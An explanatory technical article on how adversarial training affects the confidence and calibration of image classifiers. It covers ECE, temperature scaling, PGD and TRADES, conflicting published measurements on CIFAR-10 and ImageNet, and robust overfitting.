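# Calibration and confidence of adversarially trained classifiers

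## What confidence, calibration and adversarial training mean

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. It also outputs a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that users would like to read as the probability that the label is right. A change to the pixels that a person would hardly notice can make a standard classifier assign the wrong label, often with high confidence. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. Adversarial training defends against such inputs by including them in the training data, so that the network learns to label them correctly.

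Adversarial training also changes a classifier's confidence. On ordinary images, an adversarially trained classifier is often less confident than its accuracy justifies. In some comparisons its confidence is more reliable than a standard network's, but if training runs too long, it becomes too confident on attacked images. Published measurements of these effects sometimes disagree, partly because papers use "calibrated" and "overconfident" for different quantities.

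### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classifier outputs one real number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K of K classes into positive numbers that sum to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If a classifier assigns logits of 2, 1 and 0 to the classes cat, dog and deer, softmax exponentiates them to get 7.39, 2.72 and 1, then divides each by their sum, 11.11, to get probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The classifier predicts "cat", and its confidence is the largest probability, 0.665. With K classes, the confidence is always at least 1/K, so the minimum is 0.1 on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes.

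The softmax formula does not guarantee that 0.665 is the chance of being right. Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class. Once a large network labels nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower the loss further only by raising its confidence, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Label smoothing, which mixes the one-hot training label with the uniform distribution, weakens this push towards higher confidence. On CIFAR-100, the hundred-class counterpart of CIFAR-10, Guo and colleagues found that an old five-layer network had an average confidence close to its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but far too confident.

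### Calibration and expected calibration error

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence agrees with its accuracy: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Guo and colleagues write this as a condition on the predicted label Ŷ, the true label Y and the confidence P̂:

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1

No finite test set can verify this condition exactly, because confidence is a continuous quantity and hardly any two predictions share the same value. The usual remedy is to group predictions with similar confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) divides the range from 0 to 1 into M bins of equal width, takes the accuracy and the mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps:

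ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is the set of predictions in bin m, |Bₘ| is the size of that set, and n is the total number of predictions. Guo and colleagues used M = 15, as did *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard and collection of robust classifiers. Most papers report the result as a percentage.

As an example of the calculation, suppose the classifier makes ten predictions, with confidences 0.62, 0.64, 0.66, 0.74, 0.75, 0.77, 0.78, 0.88, 0.90 and 0.92, and gets the ones with confidence 0.77 and 0.92 wrong. If we divide the range from 0 to 1 into 15 equal bins, the predictions fall into three of them and the other twelve are empty.

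| Bin | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.600–0.667 | 3 | 3 | 1.000 | 0.640 | 0.360 | 0.108 |
| 0.733–0.800 | 4 | 3 | 0.750 | 0.760 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| 0.867–0.933 | 3 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.900 | 0.233 | 0.070 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.182. The classifier's accuracy is 0.8 and its mean confidence is 0.766, so on average it is slightly underconfident. ECE is much larger than this difference of 0.034 because the classifier is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the highest, and taking absolute values keeps these errors from cancelling.

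### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair for miscalibration leaves the network alone and divides all its logits by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax. For the logits 2, 1 and 0 from the example above:

| T | Logits after division | Softmax probabilities | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 0.867 |
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.665 |
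| 2 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.506, 0.307, 0.186 | 0.506 |

A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution and a temperature above 1 flattens it. The order of the classes stays the same, so the predicted label and the accuracy do not change. Guo and colleagues chose the temperature by minimising the cross-entropy on validation images. On CIFAR-100, this cut the ECE of their 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26%. Croce and colleagues instead searched a grid of temperatures for the one with the lowest ECE.

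A best temperature above 1 means the raw confidences were too high, and one below 1 means they were too low, which is how Croce and colleagues identify underconfident models. Because T is a single number, it can only correct overall overconfidence or underconfidence. A classifier that is underconfident in one range and overconfident in another, like the one with the ten predictions, would keep much of its calibration error. Overall overconfidence or underconfidence can also hide other differences between models, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) gives this as a reason to compare them both before and after temperature scaling.

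### Adversarial training

An adversarial example is defined relative to a threat model, the rule about what the attacker may change. This is nearly always a limit ε on the size of the perturbation δ in some norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, while the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. Most of the literature uses the RobustBench budgets, which are ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255 or ℓ2 with ε = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, and ℓ∞ with ε = 4/255 on ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs in a thousand classes. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so 8/255 lets the attacker move every colour value by up to eight of its 255 steps. The ℓ2 budget is smaller in total. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, it comes to a little over two steps each, though the attacker may also concentrate it on a few pixels.

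Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form, a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

min over θ of E[ max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner problem is to find the perturbation of image x that maximizes the loss L for the true label y. The outer problem is to adjust the network's weights θ so that even this worst case has a low loss. Ordinary training is the special case ε = 0.

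The usual method for the inner problem is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point within the allowed distance of x and repeats one update:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to raise the loss. PGD moves every value by a fixed step α in that direction, and the projection Π then brings the result back inside the budget. Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2 within a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, then updated the weights on the perturbed images as if they were ordinary training data. They also tried training with the one-step version, the fast gradient sign method. With a large budget, the network fitted the narrow set of perturbations that one step produces and had no resistance to PGD.

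PGD may not find the true maximum, because the loss is not a concave function of the input. The case for using it anyway is experimental. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starting points around single images and found many maxima with almost the same loss and no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

Their CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% clean accuracy (accuracy on unmodified images), compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. Its robust accuracy (accuracy when an attacker perturbs each image within the threat model) was 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Robust accuracy measured by an attack is only an upper bound, because a stronger attack can lower it, as it did here. For this reason Croce and colleagues evaluate every model with AutoAttack, a fixed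 ensemble of four attacks. Certified methods such as randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and aggregates the answers, give lower bounds.

The main variant of this scheme is TRADES, by Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split the robust error into two parts: the ordinary error, and the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. Each part gets its own term in the loss:

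L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ near x of L(f(x), f(x′))

The first term is the cross-entropy on the clean image. The second penalises the gap between the outputs on the clean and attacked images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes this penalty as a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two softmax outputs, which is zero when they are identical. The inner attack is PGD again, but it maximises this divergence and does not use the true label.

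The weight 1/λ sets the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, under a 20-step attack with ε = 0.031 (about 8/255), Zhang and colleagues measured 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy at 1/λ = 1, and 84.92% and 56.61% at 1/λ = 6. The important property of TRADES for confidence is that its penalty is zero for any classifier whose output never changes. In their toy problem, a large enough weight on the penalty leads to a classifier that gives every input the same answer.

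### Two meanings of "overconfident"

In one usage, a model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) gives the example of a model that is correct on only 80% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.9. A model is underconfident when its accuracy exceeds its confidence, which is what Croce and colleagues mean when they call robust models underconfident.

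*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) defines overconfidence differently, as the mean confidence on wrong predictions. It defines underconfidence as the mean of one minus the confidence on correct predictions. Both definitions come from *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019), which took them from work on active learning.

The two usages can give opposite descriptions of the same model. For example, an adversarially trained classifier might label 850 of 1,000 clean test images correctly, with a mean confidence of 0.80, and 150 wrongly, with a mean confidence of 0.70. Its overall mean confidence is 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.70 = 0.785, which is below its accuracy of 0.85. The classifier is underconfident in the sense of Croce and colleagues, even though its mean confidence on mistakes is 0.70. A standard classifier with 950 correct answers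 at 0.99 and 50 wrong ones at 0.80 has a mean confidence of 0.98 and an accuracy of 0.95, so it is overconfident, and it is also more confident in its mistakes. One paper could therefore truthfully report that adversarial training made the model "less overconfident" and another that it made the model "underconfident".

A little algebra connects the quantities. Write a for the accuracy, o for the mean confidence on wrong predictions and u for the mean shortfall from 1 on correct predictions. Then

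mean confidence − accuracy = o · (1 − a) − u · a

For the robust classifier above, average confidence minus accuracy is 0.70 × 0.15 − 0.20 × 0.85 = −0.065. Mild underconfidence on many correct answers hides high confidence on a few errors. ECE is at least the absolute value of the difference between average confidence and accuracy, which is essentially a theorem in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*.

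Grabinski and colleagues treat zero as the ideal value of o, the confidence on wrong predictions, but a calibrated classifier does not reach it. A classifier that gives every prediction a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence on wrong predictions is 0.9. For that confidence to be low, the score must also separate right predictions from wrong ones. The two properties are easier to keep apart if "overconfident" and "underconfident" refer only to confidence compared with accuracy, and o is called "confidence on wrong predictions".

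### Clean, attacked and out-of-distribution inputs

Calibration also depends on which inputs the test contains. Suppose that PGD cuts the same robust classifier's accuracy from 0.85 to 0.50 and its mean confidence from 0.785 to 0.62. The classifier is then underconfident on clean images and overconfident on attacked ones. A single temperature cannot correct both, because correcting the clean images requires a T below 1, which further raises confidence on the attacked images. Guo and colleagues' method of fitting a temperature assumes that validation and test images come from the same distribution, which an attacker deliberately violates.

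Calibration under attack also depends on the attack. Grabinski and colleagues therefore report separate values for clean images, for PGD and for Squares, an attack that makes random changes and doesn't use the network's gradients. A classifier trained against PGD may behave differently on Squares.

Out-of-distribution inputs, such as a house number shown to an animal classifier, have no correct label, so accuracy on them is zero and ECE equals the mean confidence. Confidence on them should be low, or at least lower than on familiar images. Croce and colleagues measure this with AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and treat it separately from what they call in-distribution calibration. Good results on one of the three kinds of input are weak evidence of good results on the other two.

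### Where ECE misleads

ECE depends on the choice of bins. For the ten predictions above, it is 0.182 with 15 bins, 0.226 with 10 and 0.174 with 5. With a single bin it drops to 0.034, because the underconfident and overconfident predictions cancel. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) describes how binning conceals opposite errors within a bin. A small change in confidence can also make ECE jump. If the confidence of the wrong prediction at 0.92 rises to 0.94, the prediction moves into the next of the 15 bins, and ECE rises from 0.182 to 0.228.

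The problem is worse with only ten predictions, but it remains in test sets of ordinary size. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that low-confidence bins often hold few or no samples, and that for a model of fixed quality the measured ECE falls as the test set grows. Using fewer bins makes the estimate steadier but more biased, as *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) explains, and bins with equal numbers of samples have a lower bias than bins of equal width. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no estimator of the squared-error version of ECE can be consistent on finite samples without assumptions about the data. Small differences in ECE between two models, such as half a percentage point, deserve little weight unless they persist when the bins change.

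Low accuracy causes a different problem, which matters more here because attacks lower accuracy. Grabinski and colleagues consider ECE hard to interpret when accuracy is below 50%. Under PGD a standard network gets almost everything wrong, so its ECE is roughly its mean confidence on wrong predictions. A network with an accuracy of 0.05 and a confidence of 0.15 on every attacked image would score 0.10. One with an accuracy of 0.50 and a confidence of 0.65 would score worse, at 0.15, although it is right ten times as often. A classifier that gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 is useless, but its ECE on a balanced test set is zero.

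Papers that report ECE do not always calculate it the same way. For standard CIFAR-10 models on clean images, Grabinski and colleagues report a mean ECE of 0.67, while Croce and colleagues report about 4% for theirs. The 15-bin formula cannot give 0.67 for a network that is right on about 95% of images and confident on nearly all of them, because ECE is at most o · (1 − a) + u · a, or about 0.05 for the standard classifier imagined earlier. Grabinski and colleagues define ECE with an adjustable exponent, and a large exponent, which gives the worst gaps most of the weight, may explain their figure. Their comparison of robust with standard models may still be informative, but their ECE values are not comparable with 15-bin figures from other papers.

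## Why adversarially trained classifiers are often underconfident on clean images

Adversarial training usually lowers a classifier's confidence on clean images by more than it lowers accuracy, leaving the classifier underconfident. Croce and colleagues found this in the RobustBench models, and a later study found the same in newer models. A table by Grabinski and colleagues seems to show that robust models are far better calibrated than standard ones, but most of this conflict comes from the metric.

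### The RobustBench measurement

Croce and colleagues took many of the 39 ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 networks in their collection, along with one ordinarily trained network. They computed each network's ECE on clean images, first without temperature scaling and then with the best temperature they found between 0.001 and 1,000.

Before temperature scaling, the robust networks had a mean ECE of 21%, compared with about 4% for the standard network. Most of the robust networks were underconfident, with a best temperature below 1. The only overconfident networks were the standard one and a robust one by Ding and colleagues, whose training method is designed to move the decision boundary as far as possible from each image instead of defending a fixed radius.

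Temperature scaling removed most of the difference in calibration between robust and standard networks. The remaining error must come from a mismatch between confidence and accuracy that varies with the confidence level. Croce and colleagues concluded that calibration was worth building into the training of robust models as well.

The most extreme network in the set, by Pang and colleagues, had an ECE of 70%. It labels 85.14% of clean images correctly, so its mean confidence must be near 0.15, close to the minimum of 0.1. The likely cause is its architecture. Pang and colleagues normalise the features and the weights of the softmax layer, a design they call hypersphere embedding. If both have length 1, every logit is a cosine between −1 and 1, and with ten classes the softmax cannot give a confidence above 0.45 unless the network multiplies the logits by a scale factor. Low confidence is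 a poor guide to how well the network ranks the classes. Suppose the top logit exceeds the other nine, all equal, by 0.46, which gives a confidence of 0.15. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 0.12 widens the gap to about 3.8 and raises the confidence to 0.84 without changing their order.

Grabinski and colleagues also trained a network of the same design without adversarial training. It too was much less confident than the other standard networks, which suggests that the normalisation is the cause. The same happened with an ensemble of three pretrained ResNet-50 networks. In both designs, the networks were underconfident when right and comparatively confident when wrong. Pang's network does not explain the average, however. If the 21% covers all 39 networks, leaving this one out lowers it only to about 19.7%.

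The results for ℓ2-robust networks are less clear-cut. Croce and colleagues write that these networks can be better calibrated than a standard one without any scaling, but their appendix shows this for only one network, a ResNet-50 by Engstrom and colleagues, which had an ECE of 1.41% compared with 3.71% for the standard network. After temperature scaling, again only one robust network had a lower ECE than the standard one, and the difference was too small to mean much (1.00% against 1.11%). Most of the ℓ2 networks were underconfident and had a higher ECE than the standard network both before and after scaling. Apart from the standard network, the only overconfident ones were trained with margin-maximising methods, one by Ding and colleagues and the other by Rony and colleagues.

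### Newer models and generated training data

The RobustBench analysis dates from 2021, and training recipes have changed since then, mainly through the use of images from generative models as extra training data. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, measured 23 robust networks from the RobustBench collection, 15 for CIFAR-10 and 8 for ImageNet, on samples of 8,000 test images per dataset. They used a signed version of ECE, which leaves out the absolute values. Errors in opposite directions then cancel, and the total is approximately the accuracy minus the mean confidence. (The printed formula has the subtraction the other way round, but their text treats positive values as underconfidence, and so do their calibration curves, most of which lie above the diagonal.)

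On clean images, 21 of the 23 networks were underconfident. The 15 CIFAR-10 values average 0.19, close to the 21% that Croce and colleagues reported, and the 8 ImageNet values average about 0.12. The other two networks both scored −0.01, which is practically calibrated. One is a CIFAR-10 network by Kang and colleagues with a layer that solves a differential equation. The other is an ImageNet ResNet-50 that Wong and colleagues trained against a one-step attack.

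The table lists seven of the CIFAR-10 networks by their creators' names. Sehwag, Gowal, Wang and their colleagues trained with generated images, while Engstrom and colleagues used only the original training set. The last column, clean accuracy minus signed error, is approximate because Ledda and colleagues use the midpoint of each bin as its confidence.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Signed error (positive = underconfident) | Implied mean confidence |
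|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom 2019, ResNet-50 | 87.03% | 49.25% | 0.09 | 0.78 |
| Sehwag 2021, ResNet-18 | 84.59% | 55.54% | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Gowal 2021, WideResNet-70-16 | 88.74% | 66.10% | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| Wang 2023, WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| Cui 2023, WideResNet-28-10 | 92.16% | 67.73% | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Addepalli 2022, ResNet-18 | 85.71% | 52.48% | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Kang 2021, WideResNet-70-16 | 93.73% | 64.20% | −0.01 | 0.95 |

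The six networks in the set that were trained on generated data, two each by Sehwag, Gowal and Wang, are all still underconfident, by 0.09 to 0.29. Generated data alone does not seem to determine how underconfident a network is, since both of Gowal's networks are about as close to calibration as Engstrom's, while both of Wang's are about three times as far from it. Wang's larger network is among the most accurate and most robust in the set, yet its average confidence on clean images is 27 points too low.

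The newest networks that Ledda and colleagues tested date from 2023. There appear to be no comparable measurements of robust classifiers released between 2024 and 2026, so it is unknown whether the latest training recipes behave the same way.

### The table that seems to show the opposite

Grabinski and colleagues collected 71 robust networks from RobustBench's ℓ∞ leaderboard, covering CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For each CIFAR architecture, they also trained a standard network for 125 epochs, without adversarial training or extra data, and kept the version with the highest validation accuracy. On clean CIFAR-10 images, they report a mean ECE of 0.19 for the robust networks and 0.67 for the standard ones. Taken at face value, these results mean that adversarial training removes most of the calibration error.

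The figure of 0.67 is too high for an ordinary ECE, however, because of an upper bound that follows from the definition. Within each bin, ECE adds up the differences between 1 and the confidence for correct predictions, and between 0 and the confidence for wrong ones, and takes the absolute value of the total. The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values. A correct prediction with confidence p therefore adds at most 1 − p, and a wrong one at most p. Averaged over all predictions, this gives

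ECE ≤ P(wrong) · (mean confidence when wrong) + P(correct) · (mean shortfall from 1 when correct)

Most of the standard CIFAR-10 networks are right on about 95% of clean images. Even if such a network had a confidence of 1 on every mistake, the first term would be only 0.05. The second term would have to supply the remaining 0.62 of the 0.67, which requires a mean confidence of at most 0.35 on correct predictions. But Grabinski and colleagues describe their standard networks as highly confident in both right and wrong predictions. Some of the standard networks are less accurate, at about 88% for the largest architecture and 76.3% for the one with normalised features, but a confident network cannot reach 0.67 at these accuracies either.

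The adjustable exponent in their definition of ECE could produce such a high value, but only if it were very large. If the ordinary ECE is at most 0.05, the version with exponent p is at most 0.05 to the power 1/p, which is 0.22 for p = 2 and reaches 0.67 only when p is about 7.5. With an exponent that large, the result depends mostly on the worst bins, which may hold only a handful of images in a network that is nearly always confident.

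The figure is also doubtful because it barely changes under attack. The standard networks score 0.67 on clean images, 0.68 under PGD and 0.66 under Squares, although PGD reduces their accuracy from about 95% to almost nothing. An ordinary ECE would rise under PGD from a few hundredths to roughly the mean confidence, so the figure probably measures something else.

The comparison therefore does not show that adversarial training improves calibration on clean CIFAR-10 images. The value for robust networks, 0.19, is compatible with the bound and nearly equal to the other two averages, though this may be a coincidence if the exponent was not 1. The separate plots of mean confidence on correct and on wrong predictions are still informative, and robust networks are generally less confident than standard ones on both. Grabinski and colleagues, who made the plots, note that adversarially trained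 networks are not always better calibrated than standard ones, especially on clean data. They claim only that these networks are consistently less confident in their mistakes.

The studies agree that adversarial training lowers confidence on clean images. If this drop affects correct and wrong predictions alike, it makes mistakes less confident, as Grabinski and colleagues found, and can bring mean confidence below accuracy, as Croce and colleagues found.

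The evidence from ImageNet is thinner and mixed. Grabinski and colleagues found a lower ECE for the five robust networks on RobustBench than for a standard one. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 adversarially trained networks with their standard counterparts and found a slightly higher calibration error, 0.0068 against 0.0056. These values are tiny because the metric combines ECE with a variant that also averages over the thousand classes, and the difference is only weakly significant (p < 0.2). Across all 326 networks in the study, robustness and calibration error were not significantly correlated.

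When Hesse and colleagues restricted the comparison to three of the architectures that Grabinski used, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50-2, they reproduced the earlier result, with a mean ECE of 0.27 for the standard networks and 0.09 for the robust ones. They attribute the disagreement to the small number of models in the earlier work. Standard networks with these architectures usually have ImageNet accuracies of about 70%, 76% and 78%. A network that is overconfident throughout has an ECE of at most one minus its accuracy, so overconfidence alone would give a mean ECE of at most about 0.25. Some of the standard networks were therefore probably underconfident themselves, in which case the result depends as much on how people train standard networks as on adversarial training.

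### How training on attacked images lowers clean confidence

The usual explanation is that a network trained with cross-entropy tends towards calibration on the inputs used to compute the loss, because cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true label frequencies. Ordinary training uses clean images, but adversarial training uses images perturbed by an attack, which the network misclassifies much more often. The confidence that minimises the loss is therefore close to the accuracy under attack.

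The ℓ∞ leaderboard has several networks with about 85% clean and 53% robust accuracy, among them a TRADES network with 84.92% and 53.08%. Suppose such a network gives every attacked image the same confidence c and divides the rest equally among the other nine classes. If it is right on 53% of these images, its mean loss is

−0.53 · ln c − 0.47 · ln((1 − c) / 9)

The loss has its minimum of 1.72 at exactly c = 0.53 and rises to 1.79 at c = 0.70, 2.01 at c = 0.85 and 2.47 at c = 0.95. A confidence of 0.85 would be right for clean images, but on attacked images, raising the confidence from 0.53 to 0.85 adds more loss on the 47% that the network gets wrong than it removes on the 53% that it gets right.

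This alone would not affect clean images. A network could in principle have a confidence of 0.85 on a clean image and 0.53 a short distance away. In the example, the mean confidence would have to change by 0.32 within 8/255 of each image. Adversarial training penalises such steep changes because they allow a small perturbation to alter the answer. The trained network is therefore smooth near the data, and its lower confidence on attacked images carries over to the nearby clean images.

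In the example, if the output did not change within the perturbation budget, the clean confidence would be 0.53 and the network would be underconfident by 0.32. If the output could change freely, the clean confidence could be 0.85, with no calibration error. The average CIFAR-10 network of Ledda and colleagues has a calibration error of 0.19, which corresponds to a clean confidence of 0.66 in the example, about 40% of the way from 0.53 to 0.85.

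Ledda and colleagues also derive the effect mathematically for a problem with two classes, A and B. Let z be the probability that an image has the label A, and let α be the probability that the network gives to A on the clean image. The attacker knows the label and can lower the probability of the correct class by β. The expected loss is then

−z · ln(α − β) − (1 − z) · ln(1 − α − β)

Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives

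α = z − β · (2z − 1)

Without an attacker, the attack strength β is 0 and the best output is z, which is calibrated. For z = 0.9, the best output drops to 0.82 when β is 0.1 and to 0.74 when β is 0.2. When z is close to 1, as for an unambiguous photograph, the best output is close to 1 − β, so the confidence is too low by almost β. The authors conclude that the output of an adversarially trained network has at least as much entropy, or uncertainty, as that of a standard one.

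They note that this result is limited to two classes and assumes that training reaches a theoretical equilibrium. The derivation also treats β as fixed, although a network can reduce β by becoming smoother, and the formula then gives less underconfidence. In the earlier account, smoothness spreads the low confidence to clean images. The two accounts are compatible if becoming smoother itself lowers confidence. A network of limited capacity that has to keep its output nearly constant around every training image may be unable to fit every label with high confidence. The formula treats each image separately, so it leaves out this competition between images for capacity.

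### Which steps the measurements support

It is a standard mathematical result that calibrated outputs minimise the expected cross-entropy. The claim that a network's confidence on attacked images approaches its accuracy on them is an inference from this. Real networks, however, train for a limited time on a limited set of images, and their robust accuracy is usually higher on those images than on test images. Training for too long widens this gap, and confidence on attacked test images then rises above accuracy.

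Croce and colleagues measured this smoothness. For each of 256 images, they searched within 8/255 of the image for the pair of points where the network's output changes most relative to the distance between them. Among WideResNet-28-10 networks, the standard one was the least smooth at every layer, and across a larger set of architectures smoothness was clearly related to robust accuracy. They did not compare smoothness with the temperatures, so its link to underconfidence is again an inference.

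A network may also seem smooth partly because its confidence is low, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Dividing all of a network's logits by ten makes its output ten times smoother by this measure and lowers its confidence, but changes none of its predictions. Croce and colleagues partly allow for this with a second measure that rescales every output to the same length. The robust networks' values on that measure are all of the same order of magnitude.

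The results of Ledda and colleagues allow a rough test of the whole explanation. If confidence on attacked images settles near the robust accuracy and smoothness partly carries this over to clean images, the mean confidence on clean images should lie between the robust and the clean accuracy. It does for 16 of the 23 networks, but this is weak confirmation because the two accuracies are 19 to 38 points apart and many values would fall between them anyway.

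The exceptions are two networks with a signed error of −0.01, whose mean confidence is slightly above their clean accuracy, and five CIFAR-10 networks, including those of Wang, Cui and Addepalli in the table, whose mean confidence is about 4 to 8 points below even their robust accuracy. The robust accuracies come from AutoAttack, which is stronger than the attacks in ordinary adversarial training, so accuracy on attacked images during training was probably higher, and the confidence even further below it. Something besides the cross-entropy on attacked images must be lowering the confidence of the five CIFAR-10 networks.

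The loss function may be one cause of the underconfidence. The TRADES penalty falls when the outputs on the clean and attacked images both become flatter, regardless of accuracy. Cui's network uses a loss derived from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, on which the TRADES penalty is also based. Softened training labels would also lower confidence. Because the networks differ in loss, data, augmentation and architecture, comparing them cannot separate the effects of these factors.

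### Norm, margin and network design

If clean confidence depends on accuracy under attack, training against a weaker attack should leave a network better calibrated. Engstrom and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 against ℓ∞ attacks and another against ℓ2 attacks. The ℓ∞ network loses 38 points of accuracy under attack, and Ledda and colleagues found it underconfident by 0.09. The ℓ2 network loses only 22 points, and Croce and colleagues measured its ECE at 1.41%, so it is underconfident by at most 0.014. These figures come from different studies, but the choice of bins is unlikely to explain a roughly sixfold difference.

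How underconfidence grows with the budget ε is less clear. Both studies used existing networks trained for standard budgets, so neither isolates the effect of ε. The ImageNet networks have half the ℓ∞ budget of the CIFAR-10 networks and a smaller average error (0.12 against 0.19), but the datasets, architectures and training recipes also differ.

The explanation also fits the overconfident margin-maximising networks. Ding and colleagues adapt the perturbation to each image, using a smaller one when the network cannot defend the image at the full radius. The network therefore classifies more of its attacked training images correctly, and high confidence on them is penalised less in training. This plausibly explains why these networks behave differently, though neither Croce and colleagues nor Ledda and colleagues test it.

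Network size has a small but consistent effect. The 23 networks include six pairs in which the same team trained a smaller and a larger network of the same family, or nearly so. In every pair the larger network was less underconfident, by 0.01 to 0.03, and more robust, as expected if accuracy on attacked images limits confidence. For example, Sehwag's ResNet-18 was underconfident by 0.14 and had a robust accuracy of 55.5%, while the larger network from the same work had 0.11 and 62.8%. Across teams, more robust networks are not always less underconfident. The transformers and ConvNeXt networks that Liu and colleagues trained for ImageNet are much more robust than the older ResNets but also more underconfident, at 0.16 to 0.19 compared with −0.01 to 0.11. Their training also differed, with heavier augmentation and weight averaging.

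Grabinski and colleagues studied two building blocks of the network, one of which is pooling, the step that shrinks the feature maps between layers. Their own method, frequency low cut pooling, aims to avoid the aliasing that ordinary shrinking causes. They used it in a ResNet-18 variant, which they trained against one-step attacks from ten random initializations. The networks were highly confident on correct predictions and less so on wrong ones, with little variation between runs. A robust network of the same architecture by Rebuffi and colleagues, with standard pooling, had confidences spread over a wide range. Higher confidence on correct predictions would reduce underconfidence, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of pooling, because Rebuffi's recipe also differs in other ways, including the use of generated images.

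The other building block is the activation function, the nonlinear step inside each layer. Most of the networks use ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Earlier work links ReLU to generally higher confidence, whether or not the prediction is right. Grabinski and colleagues compared a robust WideResNet-28-10 by Carmon and colleagues with one by Dai and colleagues, whose activation functions are learned during training. Dai's network kept high confidence on correct predictions and was much less confident on wrong ones, on both clean and attacked images.

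The authors call this a sparse basis, and it may also be incomplete. They count only one RobustBench network with an activation other than ReLU, but Croce and colleagues mention that the networks of Gowal and of Rebuffi use Swish. Gowal's later networks, trained with generated data, were among the least underconfident that Ledda and colleagues measured. Whether the activation contributed to this is unknown, and finding out would require training the same network twice with only the activation changed.

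## Robust overfitting and growing overconfidence

The developers of most networks compared so far chose when to stop training, and that choice affects confidence, especially on attacked images. If adversarial training continues past a certain point, robust accuracy falls on test images while it keeps rising on training images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found this on all four datasets they tried and named it robust overfitting.

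### What happens after the learning rate drops

Rice and colleagues repeated Mądry's CIFAR-10 experiment with a wide ResNet for 200 epochs, or passes through the training data. They divided the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, by ten after epoch 100 and again after epoch 150. Shortly after the first drop, robust accuracy on test images reached 56.8% against ten steps of PGD. It then fell, averaging 48.6% over the last five epochs. Clean accuracy rose from 86.1% to 86.6% over the same period, so it gave no sign of the decline. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *Soften to Defend* that robust accuracy on the training images can meanwhile reach almost 100%.

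The table gives the highest robust test accuracy during training and the average over the last five epochs. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | Norm | Best | Final | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞ | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| SVHN | ℓ2 | 74.8% | 73.6% | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
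| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2 | 43.2% | 37.5% | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 37.0% | 5.2% | 31.8 |

For ImageNet, Rice and colleagues continued training two networks that Engstrom and colleagues had released. The networks' accuracy varied a lot from epoch to epoch, so the size of those two drops is uncertain.

Robust overfitting does not require a sudden drop in learning rate. It also occurred with smoother schedules, though their best networks were less robust than the best network from the stepwise schedule. On SVHN, where training started from a ten times lower learning rate, robustness began to decline before the first drop. Wider networks were more robust at their best and at the end of training, but a large gap remained between the two.

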